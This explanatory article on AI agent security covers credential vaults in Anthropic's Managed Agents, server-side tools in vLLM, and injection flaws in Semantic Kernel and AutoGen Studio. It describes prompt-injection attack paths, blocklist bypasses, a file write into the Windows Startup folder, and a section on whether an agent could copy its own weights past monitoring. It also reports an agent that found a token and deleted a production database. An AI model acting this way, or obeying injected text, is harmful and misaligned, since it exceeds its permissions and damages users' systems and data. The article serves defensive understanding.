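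One response is to give each token fewer permissions. Anthropic calls this an obvious step but notes that it assumes there are things Claude can't do with a limited token, and that this assumption becomes less safe as models improve. The company instead moved the tokens out of reach of code in the sandbox.

For code repositories, this happens during setup. The service uses the repository's token to copy the code into the sandbox, then configures the copy so that `git pull` and `git push` work without the agent handling the token. On an ordinary computer, git stores a token included in a repository's address in a plain text file that any command can read. The April post says only that the service wires the token into the local git configuration, which doesn't rule this out. Anthropic's June account is more reassuring because it says GitHub tokens are kept in a separate vault, from which a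 proxy fetches them on demand.

Tools on MCP servers also use a vault and a proxy. For a Slack tool, the process is:

1. The customer stores a Slack token in a vault and names that vault when starting the session.
2. Claude requests the Slack tool.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox receives the request, along with a token that identifies the session.
4. The proxy fetches the Slack token from the vault, calls the Slack server and returns the result.

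The Slack token never enters the sandbox or the model's context, and even the harness does not receive it.

Many command-line programs read their key from an environment variable, so they need a different method. Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* uses the note-taking app Notion as an example. The sandbox's `NOTION_API_KEY` variable contains a placeholder, which the hosted service replaces with the real key when a request leaves the sandbox for `api.notion.com`. If an attacker persuades the agent to send the variable to another website, that website receives only the placeholder.

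This method fails when a program uses its key to calculate a signature, because the program signs with the placeholder. The replacement also works only on outgoing requests, so if a program exchanges its key for a temporary token, the token arrives in the sandbox in readable form.

A less obvious gap is that Anthropic's service by default replaces placeholders in a request's body as well as its headers, although most services read the key from the headers. An agent might then save the placeholder as the text of a Notion page, which would put the real key on the page, where the agent could read it. Customers can limit replacement to headers, which Anthropic describes as the narrower configuration, and they should do so wherever the program allows.

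### Misusing a credential without seeing it

Pluto Security ran commands inside the sandbox in April 2026 and concluded that keeping secrets in the vault prevents attackers from stealing them through prompt injection. According to its analysis, the remaining danger is that an attacker could misuse the permissions the agent's tools already have.

For example, a malicious document might contain an instruction to post a confidential file in a public Slack channel. The agent can follow it without seeing the Slack token, because the proxy attaches the token when the agent calls the Slack tool, as it would for any other message. The proxy can identify the session that sent the request, but it can't determine whether the customer would have wanted the file posted.

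The harm this can do depends on what the token permits. The security blogger hi120ki points out in *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?* that if a Slack token allows both reading channels and sending messages, the vault cannot limit it to reading. The customer has to set that limit when setting up access with Slack. Similarly, Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* lists the same `repo` permission for copying a private repository and for proposing changes to it, so a token supplied for reading code may also allow the agent to alter it.

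People inside the customer's organisation can also misuse credentials. In April, hi120ki found that anyone with API access to a workspace (a customer's shared area on the platform) could use any vault in it. For example, Bob could start a session with Alice's vault, and the agent would read and edit Notion pages that only Alice should be able to access. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a program that uses one person's authority on behalf of another. To prevent it, hi120ki recommends that companies keep ordinary users out of the administration console and have their own software choose the right vault for each user.

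The vault protects only what customers put in it. Pluto Security confirmed that the agent could read ordinary environment variables, attached files and its own instructions. A key or token in any of those places is as exposed as it was in the single container. At the company PocketOS, an agent found such a token on disk and used it to delete a production database.

If the sandbox has unrestricted networking, code running in it can also send private files to almost any address on the internet. By default, shell commands run without approval, while MCP tool calls require a person's approval. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* warns customers that "Model behavior is not a security control" and recommends a list of permitted hosts. Such a list limits where data can go, but the agent can still push a harmful change to a repository on a permitted host.

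### When the sandbox belongs to another organisation

Since May 2026, customers have been able to supply their own sandbox. Anthropic still runs the model, the harness and the session log, while the commands run on the customer's machines or those of a hosting company such as Cloudflare. Anthropic's *Self-hosted sandboxes* describes a queue that connects the two sides. The customer runs a program called a worker, which collects a session from the queue. When Claude requests a tool call, the worker runs it and posts back the result. The worker needs only outgoing web connections, so the customer doesn't have to open its network to incoming traffic.

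The setup instructions include a way to check where the commands run. The customer asks the agent to write the output of `uname -a` to a file, then opens the file on the worker's machine. The file describes that machine's operating system, so the command ran there.

With this option, files stay stored within the customer's perimeter, but the documentation states that tool inputs and outputs still go to Anthropic. The text of any file that the agent prints therefore leaves the perimeter, as it leaves the laptop with Codex. Anthropic's announcement of the option, *New in Claude Managed Agents*, says that "files and repositories don't leave" the perimeter, which is true only of the stored files.

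The customer's firewall also doesn't cover web search and web fetch, which still run on Anthropic's servers. In a sandbox hosted by Anthropic, a list of permitted hosts applies to both these tools and shell commands. Self-hosted environments have no such shared list, so a customer who wants to limit which sites the agent searches or fetches has to set the permitted domains on the tools themselves.

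Customers who host their own sandbox are responsible for several protections. Anthropic's *Security model* states that the company's security boundary "stops at the sandbox". Anthropic does not inspect the software inside it, and tools run there with whatever permissions the customer's process has. Self-hosted sandboxes also lack the placeholder method for keys, but customers can build a proxy that does the same thing.

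The worker also has its own key, which lets it collect sessions from the queue and submit results. If model-written code on the same machine could read that key, the code might interfere with other sessions in the queue, much as code in the original single container could abuse the tokens stored there. Anthropic advises customers who run untrusted code to give each group of users a separate workspace and environment, so that a stolen key exposes fewer sessions. Moving the sandbox to a customer's network can therefore leave credentials less protected if the customer does not rebuild the protections Anthropic provided.

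A third arrangement entered private beta on 12 November 2026. Customers can now run the harness, the credentials and the session log on their own systems as well. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude Managed Agents jetzt im eigenen Netz*, compares it with the earlier options:

| Arrangement | Model | Harness and session log | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Self-hosted sandboxes | Anthropic | Anthropic | Customer |
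| Self-hosted Managed Agents | Anthropic or another provider | Customer | Customer |

Even in the last row, Claude runs outside the customer's network (Pogorelec, 2026, *Self-hosted Claude Managed Agents keeps agent credentials in your environment*). Prompts go out and responses come back, much as they do when a developer runs Codex on a laptop. A customer who chooses this arrangement gains control of the stored history and can have zero data retention for requests to Claude, but has to secure the server, database and firewall.

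## An inference server that also runs tools

Anthropic's Managed Agents puts the model, the harness and the sandbox on separate systems. The inference server vLLM can do much of the work of all three in one place. If the operator turns on tools, vLLM can search the web and run Python code in the middle of a request, as well as generate text.

The statement "inference never executes anything" is true of an inference engine, which only turns input tokens into output tokens, but not of every inference server. A server surrounds the engine with code that builds prompts, parses output and answers requests, and developers can extend that code to run tools. vLLM's developers did so in August 2025, when they added support for OpenAI's gpt-oss models. Their announcement describes a loop that finds the tool call in the model's output, runs the search or the Python code itself, and passes the results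 back to the model.

This makes vLLM a harness as well as an inference server. Anthropic's servers run a similar loop for web search. The cloud company DigitalOcean does too, running some tools on its inference platform "during the model turn", according to its *How to Use Server-Side Tools*. vLLM is easier to examine because its source code is public.

### Two kinds of tool

vLLM offers tools through its own version of the Responses API, the interface that Codex uses to reach OpenAI's models. A draft post that vLLM developers wrote in March 2026 distinguishes two types. For a *function tool*, the client supplies a schema, vLLM returns the model's tool call, and the client has to run it. For an *MCP tool*, vLLM itself sends the call to an MCP server, adds the result to the conversation and continues generating. vLLM also has built-in tools for web search, Python code and shell commands, which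 it handles in the same way as MCP tools.

A single request can therefore lead to actions on two machines. If the request offers both a function tool named `shell` and the built-in Python tool, the client runs any shell commands on its own computer, while vLLM arranges for any Python code to run on the server's side.

Whether the server runs tools also depends on which endpoint receives the request. According to the guide to running gpt-oss models on vLLM, requests to `/v1/responses` can use tools while the model is still reasoning. If the client sends the same question to `/v1/chat/completions`, an older interface to the same model on the same server, vLLM invokes no tools.

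The server's operator decides which tools are available to clients. According to vLLM's *Security*, no tool server is on by default. To enable one, the operator must start vLLM with `--tool-server`, followed by either the addresses of MCP servers or the word `demo`, which turns on a browser and a Python interpreter. A second setting lists which built-in tools clients may request as MCP tools, and an empty list permits none.

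Clients can't add their own servers. The API has a field for an MCP server's address, but vLLM ignores it, and the developers' example request fills it with the word "IGNORED". This restriction is sensible because a client that could choose the address could make vLLM connect to private services on the operator's network. Clients can use the `allowed_tools` field to limit a request to particular tools on a server, as in vLLM's example program *OpenAI Responses Client With Mcp Tools*.

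### Six steps inside one request

The developers' example request asks a model to multiply 64,548 by 15,151 with the Python tool. With a gpt-oss model, the server's loop goes as follows:

1. The engine generates tokens. They form a message addressed to `python`, with a line of code that multiplies the two numbers.
2. vLLM checks whether the message requests a built-in tool.
3. It does, so vLLM sends the code to the Python tool, which returns 977,966,748.
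4. vLLM adds this result to the conversation.
5. It converts the longer conversation into a new prompt.
6. It goes back to the first step, and the engine runs the model again.

This time the model produces a sentence with the answer. The check in step 2 finds no tool request, so the loop ends and the client receives a response.

Step 2, which is only a few lines long, determines whether any code runs. In the June 2026 source code, vLLM checks the recipient of the model's last message. If the recipient's name starts with `python`, the function returns "true" only when the Python tool is available for that request. If the operator has not turned the tool on, the same message does not lead to execution. Step 2 is the function $\psi$ from Ruan's formula, which maps an output to an action, and it runs inside a product known as an inference server.

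The loop also stops when it reaches `max_tool_calls`, a limit on the number of tool calls. The limit helps when a model keeps searching without answering, but it offers much less protection against a harmful command, because one call to the shell tool can start a script that deletes thousands of files.

None of the six steps includes approval by a person. A client that streams the response can receive events for the start of a tool call, its arguments and its end. A program can use these events to display the call, but vLLM doesn't wait for a reply. A client can cancel a response running in the background, but this won't undo what a tool has already done. An application that needs a person to approve each action should use function tools and get the person's approval before running them.

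vLLM also has to deal with malformed calls. The arguments for its browser and shell tools should be valid JSON. With one setting, vLLM turns a JSON error into a message for the model, which can then try again. Without it, the error interrupts the processing of the request. A harness on a laptop has to make the same choice.

The client sends one request and receives one response, even if the engine has run the model many times. For gpt-oss models, vLLM estimates how much text the tools contributed by subtraction. If $p_k$ is the number of tokens in the prompt for round $k$ and $o_k$ is the number that the model generates, the tool result between two rounds has

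$$t_k = p_k - p_{k-1} - o_{k-1}$$

tokens. Suppose the first prompt has 500 tokens, the model generates 40, and the second prompt has 565. The tool result then accounts for 25 tokens, and the total input for the request is 1,065, because vLLM adds the two prompts together. A count above zero shows that text entered the conversation between rounds, but not what a program did on the machine.

### A container or the server's own machine

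By default, the demo Python tool runs the model's code in a Docker container. An operator without Docker can set `PYTHON_EXECUTION_BACKEND` to `dangerously_use_uv` to run the code directly on the same machine as vLLM. (`uv` is a program that installs Python packages and runs scripts.) vLLM calls OpenAI's separate `gpt-oss` package, which implements both options.

| Tool | What starts it | Where the action takes place |
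|---|---|---|
| Function tool | The client | Wherever the client sends it |
| Python tool with Docker | vLLM | A container on the server's machine |
| Python tool with `dangerously_use_uv` | vLLM | The server's machine itself |
| Tool on an external MCP server | vLLM, through the MCP server | The MCP server's machine or a service it contacts |

The word "dangerously" is fair because the model's Python code would normally run with vLLM's own permissions and could read the same files, including the model's weights. Running vLLM in a container would protect the rest of the machine, but the model's code would then run inside that container, with access to the weights and any keys the operator has put there.

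Docker gives the Python code its own filesystem, which removes the most direct route to these files. It does less about the network. vLLM's security guide warns that the tool's container has no network isolation by default and may be able to reach the host's local network. Three targets are especially worrying:

- Cloud providers offer a metadata service at the address 169.254.169.254, where programs on a rented machine can often obtain temporary credentials.
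- When vLLM spreads a model over several machines, they exchange unencrypted messages and accept connections without checking who is sending them.
- The vLLM server has control addresses that need no key. A request to `/pause`, for instance, stops generation.

If the container can connect to the server running the model, the model's Python code could pause that server and make every other user wait. A prompt injection in a web page could lead the model to write such code. An operator can prevent this with a firewall, or with a proxy that forwards only the requests clients need.

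vLLM describes the demo tools as a reference implementation and suggests that operators build a stricter sandbox for real use. The tools don't have to run on the inference machine at all. An operator can put them on a separate MCP server and give vLLM its address. Another option is a gateway from the company EmbeddedLLM, which receives requests in front of a vLLM server. As EmbeddedLLM's *vLLM Responses* describes it, the gateway runs the Python code and the searches, and the inference server behind it needs no changes. Whether that protects the weights depends on whether the gateway has a machine to itself.

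### When reading a tool call ran code

In the cases so far, the operator has to turn on a tool server. In the summer of 2025, a flaw in a tool-call parser (CVE-2025-9141) meant that some vLLM servers could run model-written code without one.

The parser was for Qwen3-Coder, a coding model from Alibaba that writes its tool calls in an XML format. The arguments arrive as text, and the parser has to convert them into the types given in the tool's schema. If the schema specifies an integer, the parser converts the characters `12` into the number 12. When the parser did not recognise the type, it passed the text to `eval()`, a Python function that evaluates text as a Python expression.

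Given the text `[3, 4]`, `eval()` returns a list of two numbers, presumably the kind of result the parser's author wanted. Given `3 + 4`, it does the addition and returns 7. It also runs functions called in the expression, including ones that read files or start other programs. The parser could therefore carry out an action when it should only be working out what the model has requested.

Suppose a client offers a function tool and asks its user to approve every call. vLLM parsed the call before sending it to the client, so code in an argument would run before the user could refuse the call. A sandbox on the user's computer would not help either, because the code would run on the server with vLLM's permissions.

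In its advisory of 20 August 2025, vLLM (2025) lists three conditions for reaching the faulty code:

1. The operator had turned on tool calling with `--enable-auto-tool-choice`.
2. The operator had selected this parser with `--tool-call-parser qwen3_coder`.
3. The type of the argument was missing from the schema, or the parser did not recognise it.

The operator controls the first two conditions. An attacker can meet the third, because the client writes the schema for a function tool. The attacker would also have to get the model to put the code into an argument, but asking it to may be enough. Safety training might lead the model to refuse some requests, but the operator shouldn't rely on those refusals to keep strangers from running programs on the server.

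Version 0.10.1.1 fixed the flaw. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), an entry in an open database of vulnerabilities, lists the affected releases as 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 and the severity as 8.8 out of 10.

The software company Red Hat also scored the flaw 8.8 in its own assessment. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates it "Important" and explains that it isn't critical because an attacker needs valid login credentials. That is reasonable for a well-run server with few users, but not for every server. A vLLM server has an API key only if the operator sets one, and the key protects only addresses that begin with `/v1`. According to vLLM's current security guide, the address `/invocations` gives access to the same inference functions without a key. If an attacker needs no credentials, the standard scoring formula gives 9.8, which counts as critical.

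Prompt injection could be another way around the login. An honest user with valid credentials might ask the model to process a stranger's document. If text in the document led the model to copy code into an argument of unknown type, the server would run that code. The advisory describes only an attack by an authenticated user, but the faulty parser could not distinguish text written by the user from text written by someone else.

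The contributor ranpox (2025) proposed the parser on 22 July. Before its release, an automated reviewer, Gemini Code Assist, marked the use of `eval()` as a critical vulnerability. It wrote that users can influence a model's output, and that without `eval()` the parser would leave the argument as a string. A maintainer merged the parser the day it was proposed, writing that this was to "unblock model usage", and the advisory followed 29 days later.

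Ordinary testing was unlikely to expose the problem. If the argument was `Paris`, `eval()` normally failed because Python had no variable with that name. The parser then caught the error, logged a warning and kept the word as a string, so the tool call worked. The maintainer had tried a tool-use example and a unit test, but neither would have failed unless someone had used an argument that was also working Python code.

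The parser now uses `ast.literal_eval`, which accepts plain values such as numbers, strings and lists but does not call functions. vLLM's June 2026 documentation includes a similar helper for another style of tool call, which extracts literal values from the parsed structure of the text. Both methods treat the model's output as data. Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's agent framework, needed fixes for a related mistake in client-side software.

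### A parser that could only get stuck

An earlier flaw in another of vLLM's parsers, CVE-2025-48887, was less serious. The parser used a regular expression with nested repetitions to find tool calls written like Python function calls. When text almost matches such a pattern, the software may try every possible way of dividing the text before giving up.

A simplified case shows how quickly this grows. A row of $n$ identical letters can be divided into consecutive groups in $2^{n-1}$ ways, which is 512 for 10 letters and about 537 million for 30. A short text can therefore keep a processor busy for a very long time while other users' requests wait.

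OSV's *CVE-2025-48887* (2025) gives this flaw a severity of 6.5. It affected versions from 0.6.4 up to, but not including, 0.9.0. The scores for both flaws assume an attacker on the network with low privileges who needs no help from another user. They differ because the earlier flaw, in the regular expression, could only make the service unavailable by giving the parser too much work, whereas the later one could let the attacker choose what code `eval()` ran, which could also expose and alter data.

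Turning off the server's own tools would not have prevented either attack. Both parsers also processed calls to function tools, which the client runs.

### What an intruder finds on each machine

CVE-2025-9141 was a remote code execution flaw, which let an outsider run code of their choice on an inference machine. A harmful command in Codex or Claude Code usually runs on the harness's machine instead, where an intruder would have access to different things.

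| | Inference machine | Harness machine, with a remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On disk and in the memory of the GPUs, the processors that run the model | None |
| Conversations | Prompts and responses from everyone who uses the server | The conversations of one user or team |
| Keys | Keys for downloading models and for search, and perhaps the operator's cloud credentials | The key for the model service, and the developer's credentials for code, databases and cloud accounts |
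| Files and commands | Whatever the server's account can access | Whatever the user's account can access, usually including source code and a shell |

The keys in the second column appear in vLLM's instructions. Operators pass a token for Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, in the environment variable `HF_TOKEN`, and the search tool takes its key from `EXA_API_KEY`. Code that runs inside the vLLM process can read both variables.

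Other users' prompts may be the greater loss. When vLLM stores responses so that clients can retrieve them later, it keeps them in memory and, according to the March 2026 draft, never removes old ones. An intruder could therefore find conversations that ended long before the break-in. On a server that many companies share, the prompts might include source code, contracts or medical records.

A developer's laptop exposes fewer people than an inference server does, but it can be the better target for an attacker who wants to do immediate damage, because it may hold the credentials to change a production database or publish a new version of a program. An inference server has no particular need for such credentials, and a careful operator would keep them off it.

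An intruder on the inference machine can also change the server's responses. A coding agent connected to that server would run an altered tool call, much as it would run one altered by a router. Signed responses would not help if the intruder controlled the machine that signs them. The sandbox on the laptop would still restrict the tool call.

Getting from a laptop to the inference machine is harder than going the other way. Someone who takes over a laptop gets its key for the model service and can send requests at the owner's expense. To reach the inference machine, they would also need a flaw in the server or a login for it.

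### Whether a shell gives an agent its own weights

People who worry about AI systems escaping human control sometimes imagine an agent using its shell to copy its own weights to another computer. This is possible only if the shell runs somewhere it can read the weights and there is a connection over which to send them.

An operator who serves gpt-oss-120b with vLLM downloads the weights to a folder on the server, and vLLM loads them into GPU memory when it starts. The weights take up about 63 GB, compared with about 14 GB for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. The tokens the model receives as input don't include its weights. If somebody asks a model to print its weights, it can only generate text, which may look like a list of numbers.

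Whether a command can read the files depends on the setup:

| Setup | Where commands run | Can they read the model's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with one of OpenAI's hosted models | The user's laptop | No, because the laptop has no copy |
| Codex with gpt-oss-120b on a second computer | The user's laptop | Only if the laptop also has access to the second computer's files |
| Codex and gpt-oss-120b on one computer | That computer | Usually, because the default sandbox allows reading almost anywhere |
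| vLLM's Python tool with Docker | A container on the inference machine | No, unless the operator shares the folder or the code finds a way out |
| vLLM's Python tool with `dangerously_use_uv` | The inference machine | Yes, in an ordinary installation |

Even if the agent in the first row has full control of the laptop, it has no more access to the weights than any other customer. It could try to break into OpenAI's servers over the internet, but it would need to find a flaw in them, as a human attacker would.

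Managed Agents runs both the model and the commands on Anthropic's systems by default, but the model can start responding before the service has set up a container for the commands, so the container can't be where the weights are. Access from one to the other would depend on Anthropic's internal network and on the limits around the container.

The claim is true for the last row and usually for the third, but it is less alarming there than it sounds. Anyone can already download the gpt-oss weights, so an agent that copies them reveals no secret. Copying still matters if the operator has trained a private version of the model. Altering the weights may be a bigger concern, because a damaged or manipulated file would affect every user after the server reloaded it. Codex's default sandbox would normally block such a change, but `dangerously_use_uv` provides no such sandbox.

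Copying out the 63 GB of files also takes about 84 minutes at 100 megabits per second, during which an operator who monitors outgoing traffic could notice and stop it. At 1 gigabit per second, it takes less than nine minutes. The recipient would then need suitable hardware to run the model, although a single GPU with 80 GB of memory is enough for gpt-oss-120b.

CVE-2025-9141 is an exception to any rule based on whether a model has a shell. With the faulty parser, a model could have caused code to run on the machine holding its weights by writing certain text in a tool-call argument, even if the model had no shell and the inference server had no tool server. Checking only which tools the agent had would not have revealed this.

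Separating the server's parts could reduce the damage from the next such flaw. In September 2026, vLLM (2026) published a guide to splitting the server across machines, including a new front end that needs no GPU. If the tool-call parser runs on that front end and the weights are on another machine, an intruder who exploits the parser can still read prompts and steal keys, but would have to break into the other machine to copy the weights.

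## An agent framework that turned tool arguments into code

The faulty vLLM parser ran model-written text on the inference server. In May 2026, Microsoft described two flaws in Semantic Kernel, its open-source agent framework, that could instead give an attacker control of the machine running the application. In one, a search function treated a city name as Python code. In the other, a file-copying function let the model choose where to save files. Microsoft fixed both before publishing the details.

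An agent framework is a library of ready-made harness parts. Without one, a developer building a travel assistant has to write code that describes each tool to the model, parses the tool calls, runs the right functions and sends back the results. Semantic Kernel, LangChain and CrewAI supply this code. But a mistake in a framework can affect every application built on it.

### From a tool call to a function

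Microsoft's *Function calling with chat completion* explains Semantic Kernel with the example of a pizza shop. The developer writes ordinary functions, such as `add_pizza_to_cart`, and marks the ones the model may request with `[KernelFunction]` in C# or `@kernel_function` in Python.

Semantic Kernel sends the marked functions to the model as schemas and runs the agent loop. For an order, the model outputs a tool call with the name `add_pizza_to_cart`, the size "Medium" and the toppings "Cheese" and "Pepperoni". Semantic Kernel converts these arguments from text into the types the function expects, and then calls it.

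Semantic Kernel calls a function inside the developer's running application, whereas mini-swe-agent starts a new process for each command. The function therefore has the application's access to files, databases and keys, unless it sends the work somewhere else.

By default, no person or other program reviews the tool call before the function runs. In Semantic Kernel's manual mode, described in Microsoft's *Function Invocation Modes*, the framework returns the requested calls to the developer's code, which can run, change or refuse them.

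In the pizza shop, the model supplies the size and toppings, but the application looks up the customer's cart and payment details itself and keeps them from the model. Microsoft recommends this to save tokens. It also improves security, because an attacker who controls the model's output can't use these functions to specify someone else's cart.

### A city name that Python ran

CVE-2026-26030 was a vulnerability in the in-memory vector store in the Python version of Semantic Kernel. A vector store holds records along with lists of numbers that represent their meaning, so that a program can find records similar to a query. This one keeps everything in the application's memory.

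To demonstrate the flaw, Microsoft's researchers built a hotel finder with a function named `search_hotels`, which takes a city as its argument. If a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model outputs a tool call with the city "Paris". Semantic Kernel inserts that word into a template to produce a line of Python:

```python
lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'
```

A `lambda` is a short function without a name, and this one checks whether a record's city is Paris. Semantic Kernel turned the line into a working filter by passing it to `eval()`, the same Python function that caused the problem in vLLM's parser. The store used the filter to exclude hotels in other cities and then ranked the rest by similarity.

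Only the quotation marks separate the city's name from the program around it. The apostrophe in L'Aquila, an Italian city, would end the quotation early and leave Python with a line it couldn't parse. An attacker can include a quotation mark on purpose and follow it with valid Python, which `eval()` then treats as part of the program.

The hostile text starts in a prompt that causes the model to copy it into the `city` argument. Semantic Kernel then copies it into the template, through which it reaches `eval()`. A setting that makes tool calls conform to their schemas would not have helped, because the schema requires a string for `city` and the hostile text is a string.

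Semantic Kernel's developers had anticipated that someone might try this. Before evaluating a filter, the code checked that it consisted of a single `lambda` and contained no names from a list of dangerous ones. It also ran the filter without Python's usual built-in functions. The researchers got past all of these safeguards with code that sat inside a `lambda`, used names that weren't on the list, and reached the operations it needed through Python's own objects instead of the built-in functions. Python has many routes to a dangerous operation, and a blocklist works only if it covers all of them.

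One prompt was enough to open the Windows calculator on the computer running the agent. Researchers often use the calculator for demonstrations because it is harmless, but an attacker could have started a different program.

The attack has two preconditions, according to Microsoft:

- The attacker can influence the agent's input.
- The agent's search function uses the in-memory vector store with its default filter.

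Versions of the framework's Python package before 1.39.4 are vulnerable. Users who cannot upgrade can work around the problem by not using the in-memory store in production, according to Microsoft's March advisory (2026).

The advisory also describes a more direct attack that doesn't require a model. If an application lets its users submit filter strings, an attacker can send a hostile one over the network, and the code will run with the application's permissions. The advisory is inconsistent about whether the attacker needs an account. Its explanation of the attack states that none is needed, but its severity score is for an attacker with a low-level login. In practice this depends on the application, since a public hotel website might accept searches from anybody.

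Microsoft scored the flaw 9.9 out of 10 but rated exploitation "unlikely" and listed no known attacks. The two ratings are compatible because the score measures how easy and damaging an attack on a vulnerable application would be, regardless of how many applications are vulnerable.

### A file transfer that went around the sandbox

CVE-2026-25592 mainly affected the .NET version of Semantic Kernel, which C# developers use. A plugin called `SessionsPythonPlugin` lets an agent run Python code in an isolated container in Microsoft's cloud. The code can change or delete any file in the container but cannot access the host, the machine where the application runs.

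Applications still need to move files in and out of the container, so the plugin has helper functions that run on the host. One of them, `DownloadFileAsync`, copies a file from the container to the location given by `localFilePath`. This function had the `[KernelFunction]` marker by mistake, so Semantic Kernel offered it to the model as a tool, and the model could choose the location. The function did not check whether the location was sensible.

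Microsoft describes an attack that needs two tool calls. The first creates a harmful script inside the container, where it can do nothing to the host. The second copies the script into the host's Startup folder, and Windows runs it the next time the user signs in.

Microsoft calls this a sandbox escape. The script did end up outside the sandbox, but the harness moved it there, and the container's isolation never failed. A stronger container would have made no difference, because the weak point was a function that ran outside it.

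The harm this could do depended on the application's permissions. If its account could write only to one folder of temporary files, the attacker could write only there too. The Startup folder would also be a poor target on a server that nobody signs in to, but replacing a script that the server runs regularly might work just as well.

The upload function accepted any path on the host in both the Python and .NET versions, so an attacker could use prompt injection to copy a private login key into the container, where model-written code could read it.

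GitHub's *Semantic Kernel has Arbitrary File Write via AI Agent Function Calling* (2026) lists .NET versions before 1.71.0 and Python versions before 1.39.3 as affected. Microsoft's post gives only the .NET range. The upload problem probably explains the difference. Python version 1.39.4 includes the fixes for both CVEs.

### Repairing the code

In both cases, the framework passed a value chosen by the model to a sensitive operation as if the developer had written it. Microsoft draws this rule from the two flaws: "Any tool parameter the model can influence must be treated as attacker-controlled input." It compares them to flaws in early web applications, which copied visitors' input into database commands.

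The fix for the vector store replaces most of the blocklist with allowlists. A filter may now contain only certain kinds of expression, such as comparisons, arithmetic and plain values, and may call only approved functions. The only variable it may refer to is the record it is testing. A blocklist still covers attributes that give access to Python's internals.

An incomplete allowlist is safer than an incomplete blocklist because it might reject a harmless search, but the blocklist might run a harmful one. Even with an allowlist, the framework still turns the search filter from text into code, so its safety depends on the checks being right. For a search as simple as the hotel finder's, a program could compare each record's city with the argument directly, so that no character in the argument could have any special effect.

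The .NET repair was simpler. Microsoft removed the marker from `DownloadFileAsync`, so the model no longer receives its schema and cannot request the function. Developers can still call it from their own code, and for those calls Microsoft added a check that works out the full path and compares it with a list of permitted folders. The check must work out the full path first because a path like `reports/../keys` begins with the name of a permitted folder but leads to a different one, since the two dots mean "go up one level". The similar protection for uploads is opt-in, so a developer who only upgrades may not have it.

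Developers who couldn't upgrade at once could use Semantic Kernel's filters, which run the developer's own code around each function call, as Microsoft explains on its developer blog. GitHub's advisory recommends using a filter to check `localFilePath` against a list of permitted paths.

Typed arguments can stop some attacks even earlier. Microsoft advises developers to use numbers or fixed lists of choices instead of free text where they can, mainly because models then make fewer mistakes. In the pizza shop, the size must be Small, Medium or Large. If the hotel finder accepted only cities from a fixed list, the hostile text would never have reached the template. The program has to enforce the list, because the model can still output other values if the list appears only in the schema. Some arguments, such as special instructions for a pizza, have to be free text, and the program should store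 or display these without ever evaluating them.

Manual mode could also have helped, because the hotel finder evaluated the filter only when Semantic Kernel called the search function. A reviewer could have rejected a strange city name before that call.

Upgrading doesn't show whether somebody used the flaw earlier, and a log of tool calls would record such an attack only as a hotel search with an odd city name. Microsoft advises owners to check the whole period when they ran a vulnerable version for unexpected programs that the agent's process started and unexpected outgoing connections.

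### What a more resistant model would add

Microsoft writes that neither flaw was a bug in the model, which turned requests into tool calls as intended. That is fair for the hotel demonstration, where the attacker was the user who typed the prompt. It is less convincing when a stranger has hidden the instruction in a web page or document, because a model that follows it is failing its user even if the tool call is correctly formed.

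Retraining the model would not have fixed either flaw, because the faulty functions would have remained in the application and developers can connect Semantic Kernel to any model they like. A malicious API router could also have inserted a harmful argument after the model generated its output. In the vector store case, an application that accepted filter strings from users was vulnerable even if no model was involved.

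A resistant model makes attacks less frequent. Suppose that each attempt at prompt injection has a probability $p$ of producing a hostile argument, and that an attacker makes $n$ independent attempts. The chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each attempt has a $p$ of 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Reducing $p$ to 0.1 per cent lowers that chance to about 10 per cent, but 1,000 attempts raise it to 63 per cent again. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. Real ones are not, since an attacker can learn from failures and a model may refuse the same trick every time. The calculation still shows why a low success rate protects much better against someone who can plant one document than against someone who can query a public chatbot all day.

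One good reason to invest in the model anyway is that developers can repair only the flaws they know about. Before the researchers found these two flaws, a model that ignored hostile instructions was one of the few things that might have protected a vulnerable application.

The other is that many harmful tool calls contain nothing that ordinary code could reject. For example, when a malicious document gets an agent to post a confidential file on Slack, every argument has the right type. A path check can't detect that the user never wanted the file posted, but a model that can interpret the user's request might.

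| Defence | What it can guarantee | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a function from the model | The model can't start it with a tool call, provided the framework rejects calls to functions it didn't offer | Another function may have the same effect |
| Typed arguments | The value has the right form | It may still be the wrong value, such as another customer's order number |
| Allowlist for code | Only the listed operations run | The list may be too generous, or the check may have a bug |
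| Path check | The file stays in a permitted folder | The file's contents may be harmful |
| Approval before each call | The function doesn't run until a reviewer agrees | The reviewer may miss a hostile argument |
| Model that resists prompt injection | Nothing about any particular call | Some hostile arguments still arrive |

The guarantees in the first five rows hold only if the code behind them is correct, as the old blocklist showed. But developers can test that code against hostile inputs, and a fix applies whichever model the application uses. Microsoft recommends defences at both levels, with filters for malicious prompts and monitoring on the host in case the filters fail.

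### Weaknesses in other frameworks

Other frameworks have had similar problems. Yarden Porat and Shahar Tal of the security company Check Point found about a dozen flaws in six of them, including LangChain, CrewAI and Google's Agent Development Kit, according to Claroty's *Check Point's Shahar Tal on Exploiting AI Agent Frameworks*. Callahan counts 11 in *Agent Frameworks Fail Security Boundary Test* and notes that they belong to old classes of software vulnerability. One of these classes is path traversal, which also includes the file-transfer flaw in Semantic Kernel.

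AutoGen Studio, a tool for building prototypes with Microsoft Research's AutoGen framework, had a related weakness in which the hostile command did not pass through the model at all. The program includes a local control service that can start MCP servers. In June 2026, Microsoft reported three mistakes in a development version of this service:

- It relied on a check that connections came from the same computer.
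- It required no login, even if the developer had turned on authentication for the rest of the program.
- It took the command for starting an MCP server from the address of the incoming connection, and ran whatever command it found there.

A developer might run AutoGen Studio on the same computer as an agent that browses the web. In a demonstration, the researchers asked such an agent to summarise a web page they had prepared. When the agent's browser loaded the page, a script on the page connected to the control service and sent a request to open the calculator. AutoGen Studio then started the calculator under the developer's account.

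The model only had to open a page, as its user had asked, so even a model that never obeyed hidden instructions would have triggered the attack. Microsoft says its prompt injection detector, Prompt Shields, can catch an instruction that steers an agent to a malicious page but does not intercept the script that runs once the page is open.

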